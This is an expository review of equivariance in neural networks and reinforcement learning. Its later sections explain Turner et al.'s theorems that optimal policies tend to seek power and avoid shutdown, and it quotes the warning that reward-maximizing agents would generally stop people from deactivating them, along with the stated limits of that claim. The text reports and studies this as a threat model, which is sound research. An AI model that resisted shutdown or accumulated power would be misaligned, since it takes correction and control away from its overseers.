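*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covers tasks that may not have the symmetry built into the network. It classifies equivariance by what a transformation does to a given input. Equivariance is correct if the transformed input can also occur and its true answer transforms to match. It is incorrect if the transformed input can occur but its true answer doesn't transform to match, and extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs. For a network whose output stays the same when an image is turned upside down, equivariance is correct for a handwritten 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, which doesn't become any digit.

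Incorrect equivariance forces a minimum error, which one can calculate before training anything. An invariant classifier has to give the same label to every input in an orbit. The best it can do is pick the label with the highest total probability in that orbit, and it then gets all the others wrong. So

error ≥ sum over all orbits of (probability of the orbit − probability of its most common label).

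Wang and colleagues give an example with four inputs in two orbits. One orbit contains inputs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels, while the inputs in the other orbit share a label. The classifier should choose the label of the 0.4 input, which leaves an error of 0.3 that more data or training cannot remove. For numerical answers, the error that remains is the variance of the correct answers after the transformation on each has been undone. The leftover 2d² at the corner of the square is a variance of this kind, since the two candidate displacements average to zero.

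Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy bound on printed digits, using a network whose output stays the same when an image is reflected or rotated by a quarter turn. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the digits. If the network gives both the same output, it gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy is at most 90 percent. It reached 92.5 percent, compared with 96.6 percent for an ordinary convolutional network. They suspect that it exceeded the bound because in some fonts a 9 is not exactly an upside-down 6. If so, the bound was correct for exact symmetry, which the fonts only approximated.

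In a simulated robot task, the mismatch affected actions instead of labels. The robot either had to stack two objects, where mirroring the scene should mirror the action, or sort them by pushing a red cube left and a yellow triangle right, where it should not. If stacking makes up a fraction c of the tasks, a mirror-equivariant policy can succeed at most 0.5 + 0.5c of the time. The measured success rates followed this line closely. (Chang and colleagues connect incorrect equivariance to reinforcement learning, where a local mismatch can also distort value estimates elsewhere.)

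Extrinsic equivariance forces no such error, because the network never has to give the same answer to two inputs that require different ones. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that it can help, but it can also make a task harder. In another version of the sorting task, the left and right sides of the workspace always had different shades of gray, so a mirrored scene never occurred. The equivariant policy had to learn to use the shades to tell left from right, which an ordinary network could do without them. The equivariant policy succeeded 71.5 percent of the time, and the ordinary network succeeded 99.5 percent of the time.

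### Built-in and learned symmetry at scale

An ordinary network can also learn a symmetry from examples, especially when it is trained on randomly transformed copies of the data (data augmentation). Many researchers expected built-in symmetry to matter less as data and computing power grew. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation on simulated collisions in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. Each scene contained three to ten rigid objects, and the network had to predict their next positions from the scene at two earlier moments. The physics is equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts of space, but only if the direction of gravity is part of the input and turns with the scene, much as in Norton's example of the thrown ball.

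They compared a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with an equivariant transformer of similar design. Even the standard one had some symmetry built in, because both networks treated the pieces of the objects' surfaces as an unordered set. The training runs used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With practically unlimited data, the lowest test loss at a compute budget C was roughly

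1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

Over the tested range, the equivariant network's loss was about half the standard transformer's. By the first formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. However, the budgets count idealized operations, and two models with the same count could differ in actual training time by as much as a factor of ten. The equivariant software was among the less efficient, so much of the advantage could disappear on current hardware.

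The formulas also don't show whether the advantage lasts. Taken literally, the two curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the curves converge at all. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim beyond the range they tested, and they studied only one task and two architectures.

They also varied the amount of distinct training data by five orders of magnitude at a fixed compute budget. The equivariant network's lead over a standard transformer trained without augmentation grew as data became scarce. Augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the same small dataset thousands of times, but it made no difference when training used each example only once.

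The best-known departure from built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 built rotations and shifts into the part of the network that computes the structure, but AlphaFold 3 dropped this constraint and used augmentation instead. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a broader trend away from built-in symmetry among models that generate molecules and materials, because augmentation performs about as well with simpler code and less computation. The paper adds that these models are all transformers, applied to tasks with a limited set of symmetries that transformers learn efficiently. Their success is therefore weak evidence about other symmetries. Without the constraint,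 the architecture also no longer guarantees that AlphaFold 3 predicts the same structure in every orientation. Any such consistency comes from training, and researchers have to measure how close it is to exact.

Smaller comparisons since then have not produced a simple rule. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) trained the same architecture with built-in symmetry and with augmentation on QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules. The built-in version improved faster as data increased, but the augmented version was sometimes better with little data, roughly the reverse of what is usually expected. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* found that stricter equivariance helped when it matched the geometry of the task, and that giving the networks a reference frame to break the symmetry helped consistently.

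Other researchers encourage equivariance without strictly enforcing it. Elhag et al. (2025), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, trained ordinary networks with an added penalty for violating equivariance. The trained networks performed competitively with equivariant ones and ran ten times as fast. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) lets each layer learn how far to depart from equivariance. It includes a proof that a layer converges to exact equivariance if its training inputs and targets are fully symmetric. Unlike the guarantee from tied weights, this one depends on the data and on how training ends.

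## What a symmetric environment implies for optimal policies

An engineer can build an equivariant policy network for any environment, but the environment determines whether an equivariant policy can be optimal. If the environment is exactly symmetric, at least one optimal policy is equivariant. Other optimal policies may not be, so an optimal agent can still treat mirrored situations differently.

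### Group-invariant MDPs

An MDP is group-invariant if every transformation in some group is a symmetry of it. For example, reflection is a symmetry of the five-cell corridor. Turner and colleagues instead permute only the reward function, which usually produces a different MDP.

Researchers have used such symmetries to simplify MDPs since at least 2001. Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, developed algorithms that copy values from one state and action to their symmetric counterparts. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, used symmetry to replace an MDP with a smaller one. In one example, they use a 5-by-5 grid with a goal in the north-east corner. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps north with east and south with west. Going east from a cell is therefore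 equivalent to going north from its mirror image, and merging each cell with its mirror image reduces the 25 cells to 15.

The merged corridor has three cells instead of five: a door, the cell beside it and the middle. In the middle, "left" and "right" become a single action, "step toward a door". *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent needs fewer episodes to find a near-optimal policy if it learns on the merged MDP.

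### Why the optimal values are symmetric

The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from state s. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent has to take action a first. Value iteration computes both by repeated improvement. It starts with V₀(s) = 0 for every state and then repeats two steps:

Q₍ₘ₊₁₎(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·Vₘ(s′)

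V₍ₘ₊₁₎(s) = the largest Q₍ₘ₊₁₎(s, a) over all actions a.

The sum runs over all next states s′, and Vₘ(s) is the most the agent can expect to earn from s in m steps.

Suppose Vₘ is invariant, so that Vₘ(g·s) = Vₘ(s). As s′ runs over all the states, so does g·s′, and we can therefore write

Q₍ₘ₊₁₎(g·s, g·a) = R(g·s, g·a) + γ·Σ P(g·s′ | g·s, g·a)·Vₘ(g·s′).

In a group-invariant MDP, we can remove g from the reward and the transition probability in Q₍ₘ₊₁₎(g·s, g·a). We can also remove it from Vₘ, which we assumed is invariant. This leaves Q₍ₘ₊₁₎(s, a), so the best action value at g·s equals the best one at s, and V₍ₘ₊₁₎ is invariant. V₀ is invariant because it is zero everywhere, so every later Vₘ is too. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so these functions converge to V\*, which must also be invariant.

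In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the first round gives cells 2, 3 and 4 the values 1, 0 and 1. The second round raises the value of cell 3 to 0.9, and the values stay the same after that.

Starting from zero is convenient but unnecessary, since value iteration also converges to V\* from an asymmetric start, although the intermediate values may then be asymmetric. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument that doesn't depend on the starting point. One round of value iteration is equivariant, and V\* is the only function it leaves unchanged. By equivariance, it also leaves the mirror image of V\* unchanged, so the mirror image must be V\* itself.

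### Symmetric values, asymmetric policies

Because Q\*(g·s, g·a) = Q\*(s, a), the optimal actions at g·s are the optimal actions at s transformed by g. A policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state is therefore both optimal and equivariant. Ravindran and Barto construct a similar policy by solving the merged MDP and dividing the probability of each merged action equally among the original actions that were merged into it. They note that an unequal division would also be optimal.

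At the midpoint of the corridor, where any way of choosing between left and right is optimal, only a fair coin toss is equivariant.

Ties can also occur away from the midpoint or axis of a symmetric environment. In the 25-cell grid, north and east are equally good in all 16 cells outside the top row and the right-hand column, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, deterministic optimal policies. One of them goes north whenever it can and otherwise goes east, which breaks the diagonal symmetry in all 16 cells. None of the 65,536 is equivariant, because the reflection leaves each cell on the diagonal in place but swaps its two optimal actions. An equivariant optimal policy has to choose each of those actions with probability 1/2.

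If every state has only one optimal action, the optimal policy must be equivariant. If some states have several, an equivariant deterministic optimal policy exists only if every state has an optimal action that is unchanged by all the transformations that leave the state unchanged. The corridor doesn't meet this condition because its middle state has no such action.

Papers often omit this condition. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) states without qualification that "the optimal policy is G-equivariant", where G is the group. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) makes the weaker claim that a group-invariant MDP has at least one equivariant deterministic optimal policy. The corridor is a counterexample to both. *SWAP* (2026), about robot parkour, handles ties by requiring the policy to choose matching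 actions in mirrored states. This works for two different states, such as cells 2 and 4, but fails for cell 3, which is its own mirror image. The deterministic part of the theorem by Zhen and colleagues needs the same exception.

For some tasks the exception is harmless. When a cart balances an upright, motionless pole, pushing neither way is both symmetric and sensible.

The theorem does show that building in equivariance sacrifices no reward if the MDP is group-invariant and the policy can randomize. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning. Their policy networks output a probability for every action, so in a symmetric state they can give equivalent actions equal probability. The researchers tied the weights by averaging arbitrary weight matrices over the group, which leaves only the equivariant part. They tested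 the networks on balancing a pole (25 random seeds), chasing prey on a grid (20 seeds) and the video game Pong (15 seeds). The equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones on all three, though the Pong runs covered only the first 15 million frames, compared with 50 to 200 million in a typical run. The difference was much smaller on another game, Breakout.

### Measuring an approximate symmetry

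To measure how far an environment departs from exact symmetry, Chang and colleagues compare it with a symmetric version of itself. They construct this version by averaging each reward and transition probability over the group:

R̄(s, a) = average of R(g·s, g·a) over all g

P̄(s′ | s, a) = average of P(g·s′ | g·s, g·a) over all g.

Suppose the corridor's floor slopes, so that a step to the left always succeeds but a step to the right fails 2 percent of the time and leaves the agent where it was. In the averaged corridor, a step in either direction fails 1 percent of the time. Averaging can also produce environments that nobody could build. *Approximate Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2004) describes a floor plan with four nearly identical quadrants. If an obstacle blocks the same spot in two of them, an attempt to enter that spot in the averaged plan succeeds half of the time.

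Chang and colleagues define two mismatches for every state and action. The reward mismatch is

ε_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(s, a)|,

and the transition mismatch is

ε_P(s, a) = ½·Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a)|.

The second is the total probability that must move between next states to make the two distributions equal. It is 0.01 for every step in the sloping corridor.

Next, they bound the error from running one round of value iteration in the averaged MDP instead of the real one. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, no value is larger than V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). Moving a probability of ε_P between next states can therefore change the expected next value by at most 2·V_max·ε_P. The one-step error is then at most

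δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ·V_max·ε_P(s, a).

To bound the total error, let D be the largest difference between the optimal action values of the two MDPs. A further round of value iteration in each MDP leaves its own optimal values unchanged. The difference D therefore can't exceed the sum of two effects. Applying the same round to two sets of values that differ by D leaves a difference of at most γD. Applying the two different rounds to the same values adds at most the largest δ. So D ≤ γD + δ, which gives

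D ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It effectively appears twice for transition mismatches, because V_max also contains it.

### A guarantee that is almost empty

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, the rewards are exactly symmetric and the transition mismatch is 1 percent everywhere. Then V_max is 100 and δ is 2 × 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 1.98, so the bound on D is 198. Any two values between −100 and 100 already differ by at most 200, so the bound excludes only the top 1 percent of possible differences.

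The actual difference can be far smaller than the bound. In the sloping corridor with γ = 0.99, the bound is 199, because the slope also changes the expected reward for stepping toward a door by 0.01. Solving both corridors directly gives a largest difference of about 0.0003. The agent loses very little reward when a step fails, because it can try again.

Part of the problem is the method of proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, studied how much a policy's value can differ between two similar MDPs. They point out that the usual argument effectively counts another one percent of the probability as misplaced at every step, until the total exceeds 100 percent. They obtained the best possible bound for MDPs in general by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap. This bound is about 99.5 in the example above.

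That is still half the possible range, and a nearly symmetric environment can reach it. For example, an environment might have two mirror-image rooms that each give a reward of 1 per step. The agent can't leave the left room, but in the right room it has a 2 percent chance per step of falling into a pit, where it receives −1 per step forever. In the averaged environment, both rooms have a 1 percent chance. The left room's true value is 100, but its value in the averaged environment is only about 0.5. The transition mismatch in each room is 1 percent, the same as in the sloping corridor. It has a much larger effect here because a fall is permanent, and at γ = 0.99 the agent's future is long enough for a fall to become likely. So to judge an approximate symmetry, we need to know the size of the mismatch, what the mismatched transitions lead to, and whether the agent can recover.

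Similar values also don't guarantee similar optimal actions. At the midpoint of the sloping corridor, going left is worth 0.9900 and going right is worth 0.9896, so going left is the only optimal action. Any slope in this direction, however slight, would break the tie in the same way, much as a tiny difference in depth moved the quantum particle into one of its two wells. The slope barely changes the reward a perfect agent can expect, but it determines which door the agent will use.

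An equivariant policy, which tosses a coin at the midpoint of this corridor, loses only about 0.0002. Ravindran and Barto note that a policy derived from an averaged model can lose nothing, because the best action depends only on the order of the values. Their worst-case bound on the loss grows rapidly with γ. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) gives a similar bound for roadside equipment. Real road layouts are only roughly symmetric under rotation, so the optimal policy there need not be equivariant.

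### Experiments with broken symmetry

The bound treats the largest mismatch as if it occurred everywhere, but real mismatches are often confined to a few places. Chang and colleagues therefore designed agents that use symmetry only where it appears to hold. Each agent trains two models to predict what happens next, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where their predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the agent switches from an equivariant network to an unconstrained one. If the agent always switched exactly when it should, the averaged MDP would introduce no error.

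They compared these partially equivariant agents with ordinary agents, strictly equivariant agents and two kinds of agents that relax equivariance everywhere. In the first test, an agent had to reach a goal on a 15-by-15 grid with quarter-turn symmetry, which fixed obstacles broke. The agent's input contained only its own position and the goal's, so turning the input by 90 degrees did not turn the obstacles, which is a case of incorrect equivariance. If the input had included the obstacles, they would have turned with everything else and the symmetry would have been exact.

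Each result on the grid is an average over five random seeds and 100,000 steps. Without obstacles, the strict and partial agents did equally well. As the number of obstacles grew, the strict agent's returns fell much faster than any other agent's, while the partial agent's stayed high. The partial agent also did best when half of the obstacles were passable but carried a penalty, which broke the symmetry of the rewards as well.

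In a version with 40 obstacles, the agent's moves slipped at random 35 percent of the time. The strict agent's returns recovered to a reasonable level because these slips sometimes carried it around an obstacle and partly masked the asymmetry, but the partial agent still did best.

Chang and colleagues also mapped how the error spreads. They rotated the goal by 90 degrees, left the obstacles in place and compared the optimal values of corresponding cells. The differences were largest where an obstacle overlapped its rotated image, but they extended well into the surrounding cells. As a result, a strictly equivariant agent learned some suboptimal moves.

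The results for simulated robots were more mixed. The three walking and swimming tasks used eight seeds and a million steps each:

| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | Strict equivariance and one of the relaxed methods had the highest final returns; the partial agent was slightly behind |
| Hopper | The partial agent learned fastest; the ordinary agent finished slightly higher |
| Ant | The partial agent learned fastest and finished highest |

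Swimmer is a chain of links whose left-right symmetry is nearly exact. The strict agent's success there fits the theorem, since enforcing a symmetry that the environment has shouldn't reduce reward. The partial agent had to learn when to use the symmetry, which helped little because the symmetry nearly always held.

The two robot-arm tasks used five seeds each. In the simpler one, Fetch Reach, the arm's hand always pointed at the floor and only had to reach a given position. The strict agent, the partial agent and one of the relaxed agents performed about equally well. In the other, a simulated UR5e arm had to reach a given position and orientation. The researchers assumed the task was symmetric under all 3D rotations, but collisions, contact with the floor and poses in which the arm loses some freedom of movement all break that symmetry. The strict agent and one of the relaxed agents became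 unstable or collapsed. The partial agent stayed stable and had the highest returns.

It did so by relying more on its unconstrained network, so its success on the UR5e is evidence that it helps to be able to abandon a wrong symmetry, not that the symmetry itself helps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that if something breaks the symmetry almost everywhere, as gravity can, their method mostly reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning and offers little benefit. The additional networks also slow training.

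## Why most permuted reward functions favor keeping options open

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., NeurIPS 2021) permute only the rewards, so unlike the results about group-invariant MDPs, they don't need a symmetric environment. They require one set of options to contain a relabeled copy of another. For example, they can apply to a building with one off switch and a hundred rooms, which isn't symmetric, because any one of the rooms can serve as a copy of being switched off.

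### Six ways to assign three rewards

Suppose an agent can either shut down or survive. Shutdown is permanent. If the agent survives, it can settle permanently in room A or room B. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the place where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
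| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Survive |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Survive |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Survive |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Survive |

Survival wins four to two, because the highest reward lands on each outcome equally often and two of the three outcomes require survival. (The environment also has a starting state, whose reward can take part in the shuffle. It has no effect on a long-run average, so with four different rewards the count is 16 to 8.)

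Listing every case is impractical in a large environment, so Turner and colleagues pair up reward functions. Exchanging the rewards of shutdown and room A turns the first row of the table into the third and the second row into the fourth. Each row that favors shutdown has its own partner that favors survival, so shutdown can't be favored in a majority of rows. This exchange turns the last two rows into each other, so it proves only that at least half the rows favor survival. Exchanging shutdown with room B would account for the last two rows as well, and later work developed this idea into a stronger theorem.

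Survival and shutdown can tie. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the orbit has only three members. Shutdown ties with one of the rooms in two of them, and survival is strictly better in the third. If all the rewards are equal, everything ties. The orbit-majority claim therefore ignores ties and holds if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favor survival as strictly favor shutdown.

### Visit distributions

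An agent that discounts future rewards also cares about what it passes through on the way. To include this, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. For a policy that starts from a given state, the entry for state s′ is

f(s′) = Σ γ^t · (probability of being in s′ at step t),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. In this paper the reward depends only on the state, so the policy's value is

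V = Σ f(s′)·R(s′),

summed over all states. The environment determines which visit distributions are available, and the reward function determines which of them is best.

A permutation φ of the states relabels a visit distribution by moving each state's entry to that state's new label. A set X of visit distributions contains a copy of another set Y if some involution φ turns every member of Y into a member of X. In the three-outcome example, the involution swaps shutdown with room A and leaves everything else in place. The set for surviving then contains a copy of the set for shutting down, with room B left over.

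Some visit distributions are never the unique best choice. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two rooms, alternating between them can't be better than staying in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is the unique best choice for at least one reward function and discount rate. Some of their results require a copy of only the non-dominated ones.

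### The proof

Let S be the smaller set of visit distributions and L the larger one, which contains a copy of S under the involution φ. Write S(R) for the highest value available in S under the reward function R, and L(R) for the highest available in L. Suppose R favors the smaller set, so that S(R) > L(R). Let φ·R be the reward function after φ has exchanged the rewards. Then

L(φ·R) ≥ S(R) > L(R) ≥ S(φ·R).

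The first inequality holds because relabeling a visit distribution and a reward function together leaves the value unchanged, since it is still a sum of the same products. Every value achievable from S under R is therefore also achievable under φ·R from the copy of S in L, and L may allow a higher one.

The middle inequality is the assumption. The last one holds because φ is its own inverse, so the values of S under φ·R equal those of its copy under R. Since the copy is part of L, none of these values can exceed L(R). A permutation that cycled three states would guarantee the first inequality but not necessarily the last.

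So whenever R favors S, φ·R favors L. Applying φ again recovers R, so no two reward functions have the same φ·R. Therefore, within any orbit, at least as many reward functions favor L as favor S.

The only exact symmetry in this proof is that a policy's value doesn't depend on the names of the states, which is true in every MDP. Whether the copy exists depends on the environment. The proof doesn't require φ to preserve which states lead to which, and a φ that swaps an inescapable shutdown state with an ordinary room usually won't preserve this.

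The proof also applies to the orbit of any reward function a designer might write, because it covers every orbit and doesn't assume that the agent's reward function is random. But it can't establish whether that function belongs to the majority of its orbit.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They illustrate it with a small environment. From the start, the agent can move to a terminal state, a left junction or a right junction. The left junction leads to rooms L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1, but after one step in L2 it has to return to L1. The right junction leads to rooms R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

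With γ = 0.9, the agent has two possible visit distributions from L1. Staying gives 10 units of discounted time in L1, and alternating with L2 gives about 5.26 in L1 and 4.74 in L2. From R1, the agent can do the equivalent of both, and it can also move to R2 and stay there, which gives 1 unit in R1 and 9 in R2. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 therefore turns every option at L1 into an option at R1. The terminal state has only one visit distribution, 10 units in that state.

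The paper's measure of a state's power is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of (V\*(s) − R(s)),

where the average is over a bounded distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, over which the agent has no control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest into an average reward per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At the terminal state the agent has to accept whatever reward is there, so its POWER is 1/2. From R1 it can settle in the better of two rooms, and the expected maximum of two such numbers is 2/3. L1 lies in between, with a POWER of

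(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.59 for γ = 0.9. Its POWER is below 2/3 because the agent can collect the reward in L2 only every other step.

A different distribution can reverse the order. If the only possible reward function gives a reward of 1 per step at the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, then the terminal state has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore extend the orbit-majority claim to distributions. Permuting a distribution changes which states receive which rewards, and the distribution's orbit contains all the permuted versions. Their Proposition 6.6 applies to any two states s and s′ where the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′. It shows that in every orbit of bounded distributions, and at every discount rate from 0 to 1, at least as many distributions give s more POWER than s′ as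 give s′ more POWER than s.

A distribution that is symmetric across states, such as the uniform one above, doesn't change under permutation. Its orbit has only one member, so anything true of most of the orbit is true of that distribution. A distribution can also put all its probability on a single reward function, so the theorems apply to individual goals too.

These majorities hold only for one pair of states at a time. Most members of an orbit may give the terminal state less POWER than L1, and most may give L1 less POWER than R1, but the members that do both may not be a majority. Turner and colleagues warn against inferring the full ordering from these pairwise comparisons.

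POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Someone could in principle buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two states. At the first, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. The second has three possible outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). POWER is usually higher at the second state, although an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two actions. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about.

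### Keeping options open at any discount rate

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. Its main condition is that the visit distributions available from s after choosing a contain a copy of those available after choosing a′. Each of its two conclusions needs a further condition:

- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER on average, for most bounded distributions of reward functions.
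- If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of these two actions in s, or an action with identical effects, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal, for most distributions of any kind.

"Most" refers to the orbit-majority claim, and both conclusions hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If a also offers a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse claims are false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. So a′ can't match a in every orbit, but this doesn't guarantee that a wins more than half of any particular orbit.

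On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Turner gave an everyday example. Before a shopping trip, someone can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. If they end the friendship, they can still do everything they could do without the friend's help, but they can no longer get a lift from the friend.

In the small environment, going right and going left meet all the conditions. Going left allows four visit distributions and going right allows six, including a copy of the four. Going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left in every orbit, however patient the agent is.

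The proposition doesn't apply to the choice between going right and entering the terminal state. An agent that chooses the terminal state arrives after one step and stays there. An agent that goes right reaches a junction after one step and can't stay there, so none of its visit distributions matches the one for termination. With discounting, whole paths have to match step by step, a condition Turner called "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" on AXRP.

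### Average reward and shutdown

Maximizing average reward removes the timing problem, because the steps before a permanent outcome don't affect a long-run average. Turner and colleagues therefore replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. A recurrent state distribution is the limit of (1 − γ)·f as γ approaches 1. Staying in R1 forever puts a share of 1 on R1, and alternating between L1 and L2 puts 1/2 on each.

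Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run behaviors available from the same state, D and D′. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- No behavior in D or D′ shares a state with any non-dominated behavior outside both sets.

If both hold, then for most distributions of reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain a behavior that maximizes average reward. If D also contains a non-dominated behavior outside the copy, the claim is false with D and D′ swapped.

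Without the disjointness condition, two options that are copies of each other may not be optimal equally often. Suppose an agent can stay in room A forever, stay in room B forever, or alternate between B and C, but can't stay in C. Staying in A and staying in B are copies of each other, but if the rewards are 0, 2 and 3, staying in A is best in three of the six arrangements, staying in B in two and alternating in one. The difference comes from the arrangement with 2 in A, 0 in B and 3 in C, where staying in A is best. Exchanging the rewards of A and B means that staying in B earns 2 per step, but it also raises the average reward for alternating from 1.5 to 2.5, so alternating is best.

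Corollary 6.14, the result about shutdown, compares staying forever in one state, x, with all other long-run behaviors combined. It requires at least one other state, y, that the agent can reach with certainty and then stay in. Exchanging x with y provides the copy. The disjointness condition holds because the two sets together include every available behavior. So for at least half of the reward functions in every orbit, ties aside, an agent that maximizes average reward ends up somewhere other than x. If there is also a third state that the agent can reach with certainty and stay in, the reverse claim is false.

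In the small environment, the agent can stay in any of four states: the terminal state, L1, R1 or R2. With independent uniform rewards, the terminal state gives the highest average reward about 24 percent of the time. This is slightly less than one in four because the agent can also alternate between L1 and L2.

The corollary also implies that most reward functions make it optimal not to settle in R1, so it doesn't depend on shutdown being a special kind of state. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot idling in the center of a room. Robots that maximize average reward tend not to stay there forever, but they may well pass through or pause there. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave, so it has to avoid shutdown entirely to end up anywhere else.

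The conclusion about shutdown also depends on how a model represents permanent outcomes. Pac-Man has many of them if each "game over" screen also shows the final position. Turner acknowledged on AXRP that if every game ended on the same screen, agents that maximize average reward wouldn't necessarily tend to stay alive. How often realistic environments meet the theorems' conditions is a separate question.

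### When seeking power is a detour

Optimal policies do not always tend to choose the action that leads to more POWER. Turner and colleagues show this with a small example in which an agent chooses between two actions, N and NE. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, N leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and NE to one with a POWER of 2/3, but N is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

A row of three rooms gives the same numbers. Suppose N leads to room A, from which the agent can move to B and then to C, while NE leads directly to B. The agent can stay in any room but can't go back. From A it can settle in the best of three rooms, which has an expected reward of 3/4. From B it can settle in the better of two, which has an expected reward of 2/3.

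But N is optimal only if A has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. If B or C has the highest reward, going through A delays the agent by a step. This delay matters because the paper defines optimality at γ = 1 as the limit as γ approaches 1. For an agent that maximized only its long-run average reward, the delay would make no difference, and N would always be among the optimal actions.

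POWER measures how much reward the agent can expect on average across reward functions, while the probability of being optimal measures how often an action is the best choice. An action can be optimal for few reward functions but gain a lot of reward under those few. On AXRP, Turner gave the analogy of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. Spending a step on an upgrade that adds the missing place would slightly increase their power, but for most destinations it is better to teleport there immediately.

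The two measures agree more reliably at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run behaviors. If one action's set contains a copy of the other's, the action with the larger set tends to lead to more POWER at γ = 1 and also tends to maximize average reward. The row of rooms isn't a fork, because both actions can lead to B and C. Turner and colleagues think forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

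### What the authors had not proved

The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues left partially observable environments and suboptimal policies to future work, and they said that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner and colleagues had not fully extended their average-reward result to agents that discount slightly. They proved that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. They had no matching result for the probability that an action is optimal. They only conjectured that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their model has no other agents with goals of their own, and they wrote that they did not yet formally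 understand when seeking POWER takes power from others.

Turner and colleagues also warn that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". That condition matters because an agent can resist deactivation only if its environment contains actions that prevent it. Even then, the theorem shows only that resisting is optimal for a majority of the reward functions in each orbit. Designers also try to specify good reward functions, as Turner and colleagues note, so this majority doesn't by itself give the probability that a real agent will resist.

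The copies also have to be exact. Small irregularities in the transition probabilities can prevent a match, and the paper has no theorem for sets that are almost copies. Turner said on AXRP that he suspected a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold after a tiny change to the environment. He also said that the paper by itself shouldn't significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk, because it assumes optimal policies and full observability.

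## Whether real environments meet the theorems' conditions

In a stochastic environment, a copy has to match the original in every transition probability. The AI Alignment Forum commenter ofer gave the example of an action that causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746. ofer argued that if no transition after the alternative action has that exact probability, the required involution doesn't exist, however many options the alternative leaves open.

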